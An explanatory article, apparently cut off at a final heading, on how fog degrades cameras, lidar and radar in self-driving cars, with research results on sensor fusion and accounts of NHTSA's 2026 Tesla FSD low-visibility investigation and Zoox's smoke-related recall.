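A self-driving car should slow down when it receives a warning, but it should never treat the lack of one as a reason to speed up. At one time, trouble with the data link kept alerts from reaching Tennessee's traffic managers. Even when the system works, officers may take up to five minutes to confirm the fog, and a car at 60 mph travels five miles in that time. Fog can also lie between sensors. *Alabama DOT Low Visibility Warning System* describes a system, built up after a 193-vehicle crash in 1995, with sensors roughly every mile along a bridge, and a patch of superfog can be smaller than the gap between them.

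Suppose warnings of stopped traffic arrive 95 per cent of the time, and a car relies on them to drive at 100 km/h with 50 m of visibility. The other 5 per cent of the time, it will hit the stopped vehicle at about 60 km/h. At 83 km/h, it could stop in time without a warning, and the lower speed would add only about one minute over 8 km. Slowing down for a false warning would cause a similarly short delay, so the car should act even on a fairly doubtful one.

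Trains travel too fast for their drivers to stop within the distance they can see, so they rely on signals that turn green only after equipment on the track confirms that the section ahead is empty. The equipment is designed so that a fault turns the signal red. Roads would need the same arrangement before a car in fog could safely drive too fast to stop within the range of its sensors, because today's road warning systems can show the same thing when they are broken as when the road is clear.

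## What camera, lidar and radar make of a stopped car in fog

In fog with 50 m visibility, a self-driving car on a dry road can safely drive at up to 83 km/h if it can detect a stopped vehicle 50 m ahead. Lidar may reach only about half that distance, while a camera's range depends heavily on its software. Fog barely weakens radar waves, but many radar systems have ignored stopped cars because radar can't easily tell them from bridges and signs.

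### How fog lowers contrast

Fog droplets scatter light out of its straight path. The extinction coefficient σ measures how quickly this happens. If σ is 0.06 per metre, a beam loses about 6 per cent of its light in the first metre and 6 per cent of the remainder in the next, and after d metres a fraction e^(−σd) is left. The droplets also scatter daylight into the camera, so the brightness it records for a point at distance d is

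I = J e^(−σd) + A(1 − e^(−σd))

where J is the point's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use this formula to add fog to simulated street scenes.

As the distance grows, a dark lorry and the lighter background behind it both approach the brightness A, and the contrast between them shrinks to e^(−σd) of its clear-air value. Visibility V is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Setting e^(−σV) equal to 0.05 gives

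V = ln(20)/σ ≈ 3/σ

so a visibility of 50 m corresponds to a σ of 0.06 per metre.

The 5 per cent threshold is a convention, not a physical limit for a camera. In this fog, software that could reliably use a contrast of 1 per cent would detect the lorry at 77 m, while software that needed 20 per cent would detect it at only 27 m. Training can make a large difference. In simulations by Panwar and colleagues, a detector trained on clear images found 62 per cent of the vehicles in clear air but only 25 per cent in fog with 50 m visibility. The same type of detector trained on foggy images found 59 per cent in that fog. Using software to remove the fog from the images before detection raised the share to 44 per cent at most, because such software can sharpen a faint outline but can't restore one that has vanished.

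### Why lidar loses more

A camera receives light that has crossed the fog once, but a lidar pulse crosses it twice. A pulse returning from an object at distance R is therefore e^(−2σR) times as strong as it would be in clear air. For a car 50 m away in 50 m visibility, that is e^(−6), or about 0.25 per cent.

The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, as it does in clear air. Suppose a lidar can only just detect a car at distance R₀ in clear air. In fog, it receives an equally weak echo from the distance R at which e^(−2σR)/R² equals 1/R₀². Taking square roots gives

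R e^(σR) = R₀

The table shows the results for a lidar with a clear-air range of 200 m.

| Visibility | σ per metre | Contrast left at 50 m | Lidar echo left at 50 m | Lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% | 48 m |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% | 31 m |
| 20 m | 0.15 | 0.06% | 0.00003% | 17 m |

With a detection range of 31 m, the car's highest safe speed on a dry road falls from 83 to 63 km/h. Quadrupling the laser's power would double its clear-air range to 400 m, but extend its range in fog with 50 m visibility only from 31 to 39 m.

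These figures leave out false echoes. Droplets just in front of the sensor also reflect part of each pulse, and their echo can be stronger than the car's because they are so close. A lidar that records only the strongest echo then places a point in empty air. Many models can instead record the last echo, which usually comes from the solid surface behind the fog. Zhang and colleagues explain that as fog thickens, the last echoes match a clear-weather scan better than the strongest ones. This stops working once the car's echo is too weak for the lidar to detect.

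In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a lidar discards when it keeps only a few echoes. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar, blew artificial fog in between, and recorded the full returning signal in one-nanosecond steps, each equal to 15 cm of distance. In their hardest recordings, the vehicles' echoes averaged less than 40 per cent of their clear-air strength. The vehicle's surface produced one of the three strongest peaks in the signal for only 34.9 per cent of the rays aimed at a vehicle, compared with 65.8 per cent in moderate fog.

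A third of the rays may still be enough at such short range, because nearly 8,000 of this lidar's rays fall on a car 15 m away. The software must then separate the true points from the false ones. The echo from a car 50 m away in 50 m visibility would be more than a hundred times weaker than in these tests. Ikeda and colleagues built their data set so that researchers can train software to recover weak echoes from the full signal, which ordinary lidars discard.

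### The test car of Bijelic and colleagues

A single drive through fog, like the one in YouTuber Mark Rober's 2025 video, can't show how each sensor's performance changes with fog density. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020) recorded data from several kinds of sensor side by side on one car: two colour cameras, two lidars with ranges of 100 and 120 m, and a 77 GHz radar. The car also carried a gated camera and a thermal camera, which are much rarer in cars.

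A gated camera sends out a flash of laser light and opens its shutter after a short delay. Light takes 267 nanoseconds to travel to an object 40 m away and back, and 400 nanoseconds if the object is 60 m away. If the shutter is open only between those times, the camera records the flash's reflections from that stretch of road. Light scattered back by nearer droplets arrives before the shutter opens, so the camera avoids most of the glare from its own flash. But the flash still crosses the fog twice and loses as much light as a lidar pulse, so gating improves the contrast without making the car any brighter. By recording several stretches of road, the camera can also estimate distance.

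A thermal camera records heat radiation, which crosses the fog only once. The contrast in its image comes from differences in temperature and shrinks by the same factor, e^(−σd), with σ taken at thermal wavelengths. These are around 10 micrometres, and σ is lower than for visible light if the droplets are much smaller than that. If the droplets are large, the thermal camera has little advantage.

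The thermal camera on the test car could detect temperature differences as small as about 0.1 °C. Suppose the back of a stopped car is 5 °C warmer than its surroundings and σ is 0.06. From 50 m away it appears 0.25 °C warmer, which the camera can detect, but from 75 m the difference is only about 0.06 °C. If smaller droplets halve σ, the difference at 75 m is about 0.5 °C. A car that has just stopped has a warm exhaust and tyres, but after a long wait it may be almost as cold as the road.

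### Fog on the road and in a chamber

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They labelled about 1,000 frames in light fog, with visibility below 1 km, and another 1,000 in dense fog, with visibility below 100 m. Dense fog was rare even on a trip planned around bad weather, so they also recorded 35,000 frames in a fog chamber with visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m, by day and night.

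The colour camera and the lidars performed worse as the fog thickened, while the radar was hardly affected and the gated camera suppressed much of the scattered light. When visibility was below 50 m, the lidars' range fell to 25 m. In 50 m visibility, the range formula gives 24 to 26 m for lidars with the same clear-air ranges. A car that relied on the lidars alone could safely drive at only about 55 km/h on a dry road.

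Because foggy training data were so scarce, the researchers trained their detection software only on clear weather. They wanted it to recognise from the data themselves which sensor still provided useful information. To do this, it divides each sensor's image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and calculates the entropy of each patch:

ρ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A patch of uniform grey fog has an entropy of zero, and a patch with many different brightness values has a high one.

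Each sensor has its own branch of the neural network, and the branches exchange information at several stages. At each exchange, the network turns the entropy into a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensors' data by it, which can reduce the contribution of blank patches. During training, the researchers also switched off sensors at random and set their entropy to zero, so the network learned to work with missing sensors before it was given any data recorded in fog. But high entropy does not guarantee useful data, since random noise also has high entropy.

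The table gives the average precision for cars on the road that are moderately difficult to detect. This score combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100.

| Sensors | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 |
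| All four, combined only at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 |
| All four, exchanging data without entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 |
| All four, exchanging data with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Lidar's score more than halved in dense fog. When the network combined the four sensors only at the end, it did worse in dense fog than the colour camera alone, because it had learned in clear weather to rely on lidar. Adding a sensor can make a car less safe unless the software detects when that sensor has degraded. The network avoided most of this loss when it exchanged data between the sensors at several stages, and weighting that data by entropy raised its score above the camera's.

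In dense fog, the full system scored only about 3 points higher than the colour camera, and for the easiest cars it did no better (87.7 against the camera's 87.9). The camera's score did not fall in fog partly because the foggy scenes were simpler, with fewer cars hidden behind others, so scores from different weather are hard to compare. The software also only had to draw boxes around cars in an image, not measure their distance, so the results don't give the detection range a self-driving car needs to choose its speed.

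### Later results by distance

*SAMFusion* (Palladin, Dietze and colleagues, 2025) used the same recordings to locate objects in three dimensions. Its system also combines colour and gated cameras, lidar and radar, but learns to rely more on lidar at short range and more on radar farther away. In fog, it scored 96.5 for cars within 30 m, 92.4 between 30 and 50 m, and 53.0 between 50 and 80 m. The best systems with only a colour camera and lidar scored 95.8, 87.7 and 52.3.

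The gain of less than a point beyond 50 m may understate the benefit, because the car labels left out any car with fewer than five lidar points, and in fog these are the cars that matter most. The pedestrian labels were more complete, and on pedestrians the new system scored 34.3 between 50 and 80 m, twice the best competitor's 17.1. Pedestrians also matter in a pile-up because people get out of their damaged cars. But 34.3 is still a poor score, especially as the test accepted a box that overlapped the true one by only 10 per cent.

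The gated camera helped mainly in the dark. Adding it to the other three sensors raised the score for pedestrians at this distance from 21.0 to 26.9 at night, but only from 35.0 to 35.6 by day. These figures cover all weather, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from blocking scattered light in fog.

### Why radar can miss a stopped car

A 77 GHz radar wave is about 4 mm long, roughly a hundred times the diameter of even a large fog droplet, so fog barely weakens it. On the round trip to a car 50 m away in 50 m visibility, radar loses roughly 5 per cent of its signal, while lidar loses 99.75 per cent. Radar scored poorly in the test by Bijelic and colleagues partly because their network had to draw boxes in a camera image. Their radar did not measure height and reported at most 100 points, which is too few to outline a car but may be enough to locate one.

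Recognising that an echo comes from a stopped car is much harder than receiving the echo. For a radar moving at speed v, a stationary object at an angle θ from the direction of travel approaches at v cos θ. The software can calculate this speed for every direction and subtract it. This makes moving cars stand out, but it leaves a stopped car with a speed of zero, the same as the road, guard rails, signs and bridges.

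Small differences in approach speed between directions don't help the radar much either. According to *SAFERad* (2025), most car radars can distinguish speeds about 0.25 m/s apart. At 100 km/h, a stationary object has to be nearly 8° to the side before its approach speed differs by that much from that of a stopped car straight ahead. At 50 m, the radar therefore can't use speed to separate the car from stationary objects within almost 7 m on either side. It must rely on distance and direction instead. With an angular resolution of 1°, it can separate objects about 0.9 m apart at 50 m and 1.7 m apart at 100 m.

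Older radars also measure height poorly or not at all. A bridge 4.5 m higher than the radar appears only 2.6° above the horizontal from 100 m away. A radar that can't measure this angle registers the bridge as an object straight ahead, with the same approach speed as a stopped lorry. The echo will fade as the car gets closer and the bridge leaves the beam, but a car at 100 km/h needs 70 m to stop on dry asphalt and may not be able to wait for that before braking.

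Bridges and signs are also far more common than stopped vehicles. If a car passes 1,000 of them for every stopped vehicle in its lane and mistakes 1 per cent for obstacles, it will brake unnecessarily ten times for every time it brakes for a real obstacle. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites test data from the company comma.ai in which overhead structures caused two of ten automatic emergency brakings. Guard rails make detection harder still because they produce many echoes and can reflect radar waves along indirect paths.

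Many manufacturers therefore made their systems give less weight to radar echoes from stationary objects. According to *Radar sensor*, a page in a Volvo owner's manual, the adaptive cruise control does not brake for slow or stationary vehicles. Suzuki warns Baleno drivers that the radar may miss stopped vehicles and may also react to footbridges, overpasses and road signs, so giving stationary echoes less weight does not prevent every false alarm. Tesla, which also had problems with phantom braking, eventually removed radar from its new cars.

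A radar system can do better with a car that stops while being tracked, because the earlier movement shows that the echo comes from a vehicle. In a fog pile-up, though, the cars ahead have often stopped before they come within range. Another common compromise is to brake for a stationary echo only if a camera also recognises a vehicle there. This works well in clear air. In fog with 50 m visibility, the radar may receive the echo from 150 m away, but the car won't brake until the camera recognises the vehicle at perhaps 50 m, so the system loses radar's main advantage.

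### What imaging radar changes

Imaging radar measures height as well as direction, distance and speed, so it is often called 4D radar. Its angular resolution in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a resolution of 1° at 77 GHz requires an antenna about 22 cm across. Engineers can avoid filling this area with antennas by combining several transmitters and receivers. For example, 12 transmitters and 16 receivers form 192 pairs, which act like an array of 192 antennas.

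With a vertical resolution of 1°, the radar can distinguish a lorry on the road from a bridge above it at 100 m. The car no longer has to ignore every stationary echo and can brake before its camera recognises anything. At 200 m, the bridge in the earlier example is only 1.3° above the horizontal, so the distinction becomes uncertain again. A car parked directly under a bridge is also hard to distinguish from it, because the two echoes come from the same distance and differ only in height.

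Better software can extract more information from the same radar signal. NVIDIA's *Perceiving with Confidence* describes a neural network that learns from lidar scans with hand-labelled cars to recognise the shape and orientation of cars in radar echoes. The company says this makes it feasible to detect stationary vehicles, including those under overpasses. In *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024), a learned detector produced more points than the conventional method and mostly preserved the cars' positions and shapes.

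The conventional method also produced a ring of false points around the radar, at the same distance as a van. Every antenna picks up some signal from directions outside its main beam, so a strong reflector can seem to be in several places. Marenko (2022), in *Countering the ‘Phantom Braking’ Phenomenon*, claims that imaging radar detects almost no phantom objects. Marenko runs Arbe, which makes such radars, and the RaDelft example shows why the claim needs independent testing.

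### Radar and lidar together in fog

Researchers have used K-Radar, a collection of recordings in seven kinds of weather, to test imaging radar together with lidar. In *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained systems on data without fog and then tested them in real fog. Their own system uses radar to restore degraded lidar data before combining the two. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) included fog in the training data and added a camera.

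The table gives the average precision for cars in real fog. The position score covers only the car's location on the road, seen from above, while the full score also covers its height. Both require more overlap with the true box than Palladin and colleagues' tests do.

| Study | System | Fog in training | Position score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Radar only | No | 72.4 | 10.4 |
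| Li and colleagues | Earlier radar and lidar system | No | 81.3 | 36.7 |
| Li and colleagues | Radar restores lidar data | No | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| Park and colleagues | Earlier radar and lidar system | Yes | 89.7 | 73.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Same system with weighted camera | Yes | 93.9 | 79.3 |

These results are far better than lidar's score of 25 in the 2019 dense-fog test, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Radar alone located most cars on the road but scored badly when height was included. Finer vertical resolution has therefore reduced radar's old weakness but not removed it. Lidar still adds a lot, at least in fog thin enough for its pulses to return.

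The high scores in fog partly reflect easy recordings. The system of Li and colleagues scored 68.4 for position in normal weather, 20 points less than in fog, even though fog doesn't help its sensors. When they added simulated fog to lidar scans from normal weather, the position score fell from 68.8 in light fog to 44.7 in medium fog and 35.2 in heavy fog. Radar alone scored 34.6 in heavy fog, so the lidar was adding almost nothing, and restoring its data no longer helped.

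Park and colleagues work on the problem that Bijelic and colleagues tackled with entropy. Park's network learns to estimate how reliable each part of the camera image is, using images labelled as clean or fully obscured and comparing the image with the radar and lidar data. When snow, rain or fog obscured the whole image, adding the camera without this estimate lowered the position score from 59.0 to 55.6, but with the estimate the score stayed at 59.0. The system processed only about four frames a second in their tests, so a car at 83 km/h would travel 5.5 m between frames.

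Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, convert the data from all three sensors into a common form so that their system can keep working when one degrades or fails. It reached a position score of 87.2 and a full score of 73.6 across all of K-Radar. Radar helped much less in the simulations by Panwar and colleagues, where adding it to a camera and lidar raised the score in 50 m visibility only from 65.5 to 66.3. Their simulated radar faced forwards and covered less than half of the labelled vehicles, which probably limited the gain.

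These scores can't be used directly as detection ranges because they mix near and far cars. They also don't separate stopped cars from moving ones, although stopped cars are harder for radar to detect. Park and colleagues' system also covers only the first 72 m of road. A car at 100 km/h needs 70 m to stop on dry asphalt, and about 112 m if the fog has wetted the road and lowered the grip to 0.4. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the car could safely drive at 100 km/h in fog.

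## Two defect cases in the United States: Tesla in fog and glare, Zoox in smoke

In July 2026, the American regulator NHTSA asked Tesla how far ahead its cars can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. The request was part of an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. That month Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled its entire fleet because one of its cars had driven into heavy smoke at a fire. FSD uses only cameras, while Zoox's cars also have lidar, radar and thermal cameras.

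### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area of poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of conditions that reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y hit the pedestrian, and the other three cars were Model 3s. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

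NHTSA wanted to know whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) excluded ordinary rain and darkness, which a car can handle with its wipers and headlights. NHTSA also suspected that some drivers didn't know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to decide whether it is too foggy to use the system.

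Tesla submitted its first answers in December 2024. It asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret permanently, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could learn from its explanations of how FSD performs in reduced visibility. Most of what the public knows about those answers therefore comes from NHTSA's summaries.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, describes this as the last stage before the agency closes a case or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the rest from mandatory crash reports or the media. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

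Whether nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is a low number depends on how far people drove with FSD in fog, dust and glare, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for the total mileage driven with FSD, but not for the mileage in poor visibility. The count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

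Redacted records make it even harder for outsiders to count such crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from the federal files on those crashes, which may not have involved poor visibility.

Between 2024 and 2026, NHTSA also narrowed the alleged defect. At first it covered any failure to detect poor visibility or respond to it. It now covers only failures to detect degraded camera performance or warn the driver about it. NHTSA can therefore find a defect by showing that drivers don't learn in time that the cameras have stopped working properly, without showing that cameras are unsuitable for driving in fog.

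### Losing the vehicle ahead

Tesla introduced degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's answers, all in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were, or whether the nine include them.

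Losing track of a vehicle is particularly dangerous because software that controls the distance to the car ahead normally speeds the car up again when the lane is clear. If a car following another at 60 km/h with a gap of 25 m loses track of it and accelerates gently at 1 m/s², it will hit the car ahead after about seven seconds, travelling 25 km/h faster than that car. NHTSA does not report that any of the Teslas accelerated in this way, but even a car that holds its speed will crash if the one ahead brakes.

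Both functions can fail for the same reason. An image in which fog hides a lorry looks much like an image of an empty road in fog, so a system that misses the lorry may also fail to detect that fog is blocking its view. Nothing would then prompt it to slow down or warn the driver.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and would probably have made no difference in the other six. Even in those three, an earlier warning might not have led the driver to brake in time. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original and updated systems.

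### How early a warning must come

A warning can be useful even when the driver can see the fog, because the driver can't see how well the cameras are working. A low sun may blind a forward camera while a driver in sunglasses still has a good view of the road, and the car may have driven through many earlier patches of glare without trouble.

The warning also has to leave the driver enough time. The table again uses the road engineers' values for a human driver (a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and a braking deceleration of 3.4 m/s²).

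| Speed | Distance needed to stop after a warning | Time to reach the obstacle without braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 63 m | 4.5 s |
| 80 km/h | 128 m | 5.8 s |
| 100 km/h | 183 m | 6.6 s |
| 120 km/h | 247 m | 7.4 s |

At 100 km/h, a driver who is warned two seconds before reaching a stopped lorry will hit it before touching the brake. If visibility is 50 m, a warning issued when the cameras detect the lorry comes too late for the driver to stop, even at 50 km/h. The system has to warn about the fog itself, preferably before the car enters it. These figures are optimistic for a driver who has been supervising for an hour with little to do.

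Frequent warnings are a problem too, because drivers may start to ignore them. A system that checks its cameras once a second and wrongly reports a problem in 0.1 per cent of checks will give between three and four false warnings an hour. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen may miss it. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers.

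The car can also slow down by itself. *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025), from the fan site Tesla Oracle, describes a tester's drive in a heavy downpour. FSD limited the top speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions instead of the usual one about degraded performance. This is only one drive, but slowing down is better than only warning the driver, because it shortens the stopping distance even if the driver does nothing.

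### The evidence NHTSA wants

The July 2026 request contains 24 numbered questions. Together they cover most of what a manufacturer should know about a system that people use in fog, although NHTSA was gathering evidence and not setting a standard.

In its eighth question, NHTSA asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect an object and classify it in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. For example, the software might detect a dark shape at 70 m but recognise it as a lorry only at 40 m. NHTSA also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed, and how thick the fog was when Tesla took each measurement. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change.

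With these distances, anyone could calculate a safe speed. At 50 m, for example, the highest safe speed on a dry road is 83 km/h if the car brakes by itself, but 43 km/h if it relies on the driver to react. Both speeds would be too high if the system reached its maximum distance only some of the time.

The seventh question covers each stage of the warning. Tesla must state how much time passes between fog first coming into view and the system recognising it, how long the system then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when the alert appears, and how long after the alert the system hands control to the driver. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m during each second of this process. Tesla must also describe any braking or steering before the handover and list the conditions that the system can't recognise.

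NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. It asks how often two versions of the degradation software raised correct and false alarms, how often they missed a problem, and how much of their training data showed fog, glare or dust. It also asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether the change made the system miss more real hazards. The answers would show whether Tesla had made the cars more comfortable but less safe.

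For each crash, NHTSA wants the speed at impact and the time since the last visibility alert. It counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the final 15 seconds, even if the system handed over control just before impact.

The fourth question, which has attracted the most attention, is about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla included in its earlier answers. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the tests, messages and technical papers behind it. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the document isn't public, so it could be anything from a formal safety assessment to one engineer's argument.

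NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they imply more ability than the system has. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when fog appears. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already told Tesla she was concerned that a new function might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

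### Deadlines and the state of the case

Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 or risk a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. A week before the deadline, it asked for more time on eight of the questions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for these to 23 September, including the questions about the radar document, the individual crashes and the changes to reduce false braking. The detection distances and warning intervals were still due on 12 August.

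As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public version of Tesla's answers, and no recall or closure in this case. On 4 December, NHTSA closed a petition about sudden unintended acceleration in Teslas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, but that case did not concern visibility.

Tesla has meanwhile kept changing the software. In its release notes of 26 August, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), Tesla mentions an upgraded vision network with better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios". The notes on that upgrade include no detection distances, so they leave NHTSA's question unanswered. Frequent updates also complicate the investigation, because cars on the road today may behave differently from those that crashed.

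### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two reasons Musk has given for removing radar. The first is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to do the same. The second is that once Tesla's vision software had become good enough, radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information.

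The second argument is worth taking seriously, given the trouble older radars had with bridges. If radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose between them, and it will sometimes choose wrongly. In dense fog, one of the networks that Bijelic and colleagues tested did worse with four sensors than with a colour camera alone. A company that can't combine its sensors well may be better off with one kind of sensor.

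But their best network did slightly better than the camera, so the problem can be solved, and bridges cause fewer errors with imaging radar. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, Musk once conceded in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but he thought no available radar was good enough. Electrek also reports that Tesla removed radar against its engineers' advice.

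Human eyesight is too low a standard for driving in fog. People crash in fog, as drivers did on Interstate 55, because they can't see through it. A car with cameras that only matched human sight would still have to slow down to drive safely, and FSD can do that only if it recognises the fog.

Radar would be especially useful for the failures that NHTSA describes. NHTSA doesn't specify whether the vehicles the system lost track of were moving. If they were, even basic radar would probably have helped. If they were stopped, the benefit would have depended on the radar's quality.

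A second kind of sensor can also show when the first has degraded. If radar tracks a car 80 m ahead and the camera doesn't detect it, the camera is probably impaired. This disagreement between sensors, which Musk treats as noise, is the best available warning. A car with only cameras has to detect the impairment from the images themselves, or from a map that shows what should be visible.

### Direct photon counting

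Tesla's answer to glare is a technique it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, the company said on an April 2025 earnings call that this breakthrough eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has since asked Tesla which cars have it, how it works and what the tests showed.

The name suggests that the neural network receives the camera's raw measurements. Each pixel collects photons, and the electronics turn the amount of light into a number. Ordinary image processing then compresses these numbers into a picture that looks natural to people, but the compression can merge similar shades in very bright or very dark areas. A network that uses the raw numbers can still distinguish those shades, so it might find the outline of a car near a low sun where the processed picture is plain white.

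This could be a real improvement, but "eliminates" is a strong claim. A pixel that has collected all the light it can hold gives its maximum reading whatever is in front of it. Dirt on the windscreen and reflections inside the lens also spread sunlight over the image before any counting begins.

The possible gain from raw measurements is smaller in fog. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects an average of N photons has a relative noise of about 1/√N. In fog with 50 m visibility, a dark lorry 50 m away keeps 5 per cent of its contrast. If that contrast started at 100 per cent, the noise equals it when the pixel collects 400 photons. At 100 m only 0.25 per cent is left, so the pixel needs 160,000 photons, 400 times as many, to bring the noise down to that level. A lorry covers many pixels and the software can average them, so raw measurements might well extend the range by some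 metres. But real fog is uneven, and its variations in brightness can easily hide a 0.25 per cent difference.

The argument for using only cameras therefore depends on measurements that Tesla has not published. If its cars recognise vehicles in fog far enough ahead for the speed they choose, or reliably slow down when they can't, they don't need radar to be safe. The nine crashes are a reason to doubt that the cars do this, but they aren't conclusive because they involved several versions of a system that Tesla has kept revising.

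### The Zoox car at the fire

Zoox's cars have no driver to warn. On 20 June 2026, an empty one came to heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a Zoox employee working remotely. Afterwards, the first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

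Nobody was hurt, but the car braked hard only after it had driven into an area where firefighters might be on foot. The remote employee could help it leave but had not stopped it from entering. Remote guidance is useful when a stationary car needs a decision, but a person who has to connect, look at the images and react can hardly intervene in the last second or two before a collision.

Zoox told NHTSA about the incident on 25 June, and its safety committee decided on a recall on 7 July. As an interim remedy, the company strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On 15 July, 25 days after the incident, it released new software to all 105 recalled cars. Zoox says the update improves the cars' existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

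The company left the field for the cause blank, and it has not explained what the sensors recorded. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) says the software may fail to detect the smoke, which allows the car to enter an area of low visibility. The description doesn't specify whether the software missed the smoke, detected it too late or classified it as something harmless.

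Zoox also hasn't published any tests of the remedy, and a period without incidents would prove little. The company had used the affected software for about two months before the fire and says it has had no other event of this kind. If such events happened once every two months on average, Zoox would have a 37 per cent chance of going two months without one even if the update did nothing. Driving the cars repeatedly towards artificial smoke on a closed course would provide much better evidence.

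### The letter on first responders

On 8 July, the day after Zoox's decision, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars, describing a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked emergency vehicles and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

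Morrison called this a functional insufficiency, the safety engineering term for a system that works as designed but can't do what the situation requires. Morrison also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". A fleet that drives all day in a large city will encounter fires regularly, even if a single car seldom does, and each mistake can delay rescuers.

NHTSA demanded action in the letter but did not set a specific technical requirement. It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter did not name companies or incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) adds that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines or jail, while the penalty for a company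 is unclear.

*Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) reports the recall alongside the letter, but the dates show that the letter can't have prompted Zoox's decision. NHTSA may still have influenced the decision, because Zoox had been discussing the incident with the agency since late June.

### Why more sensors did not keep the car out

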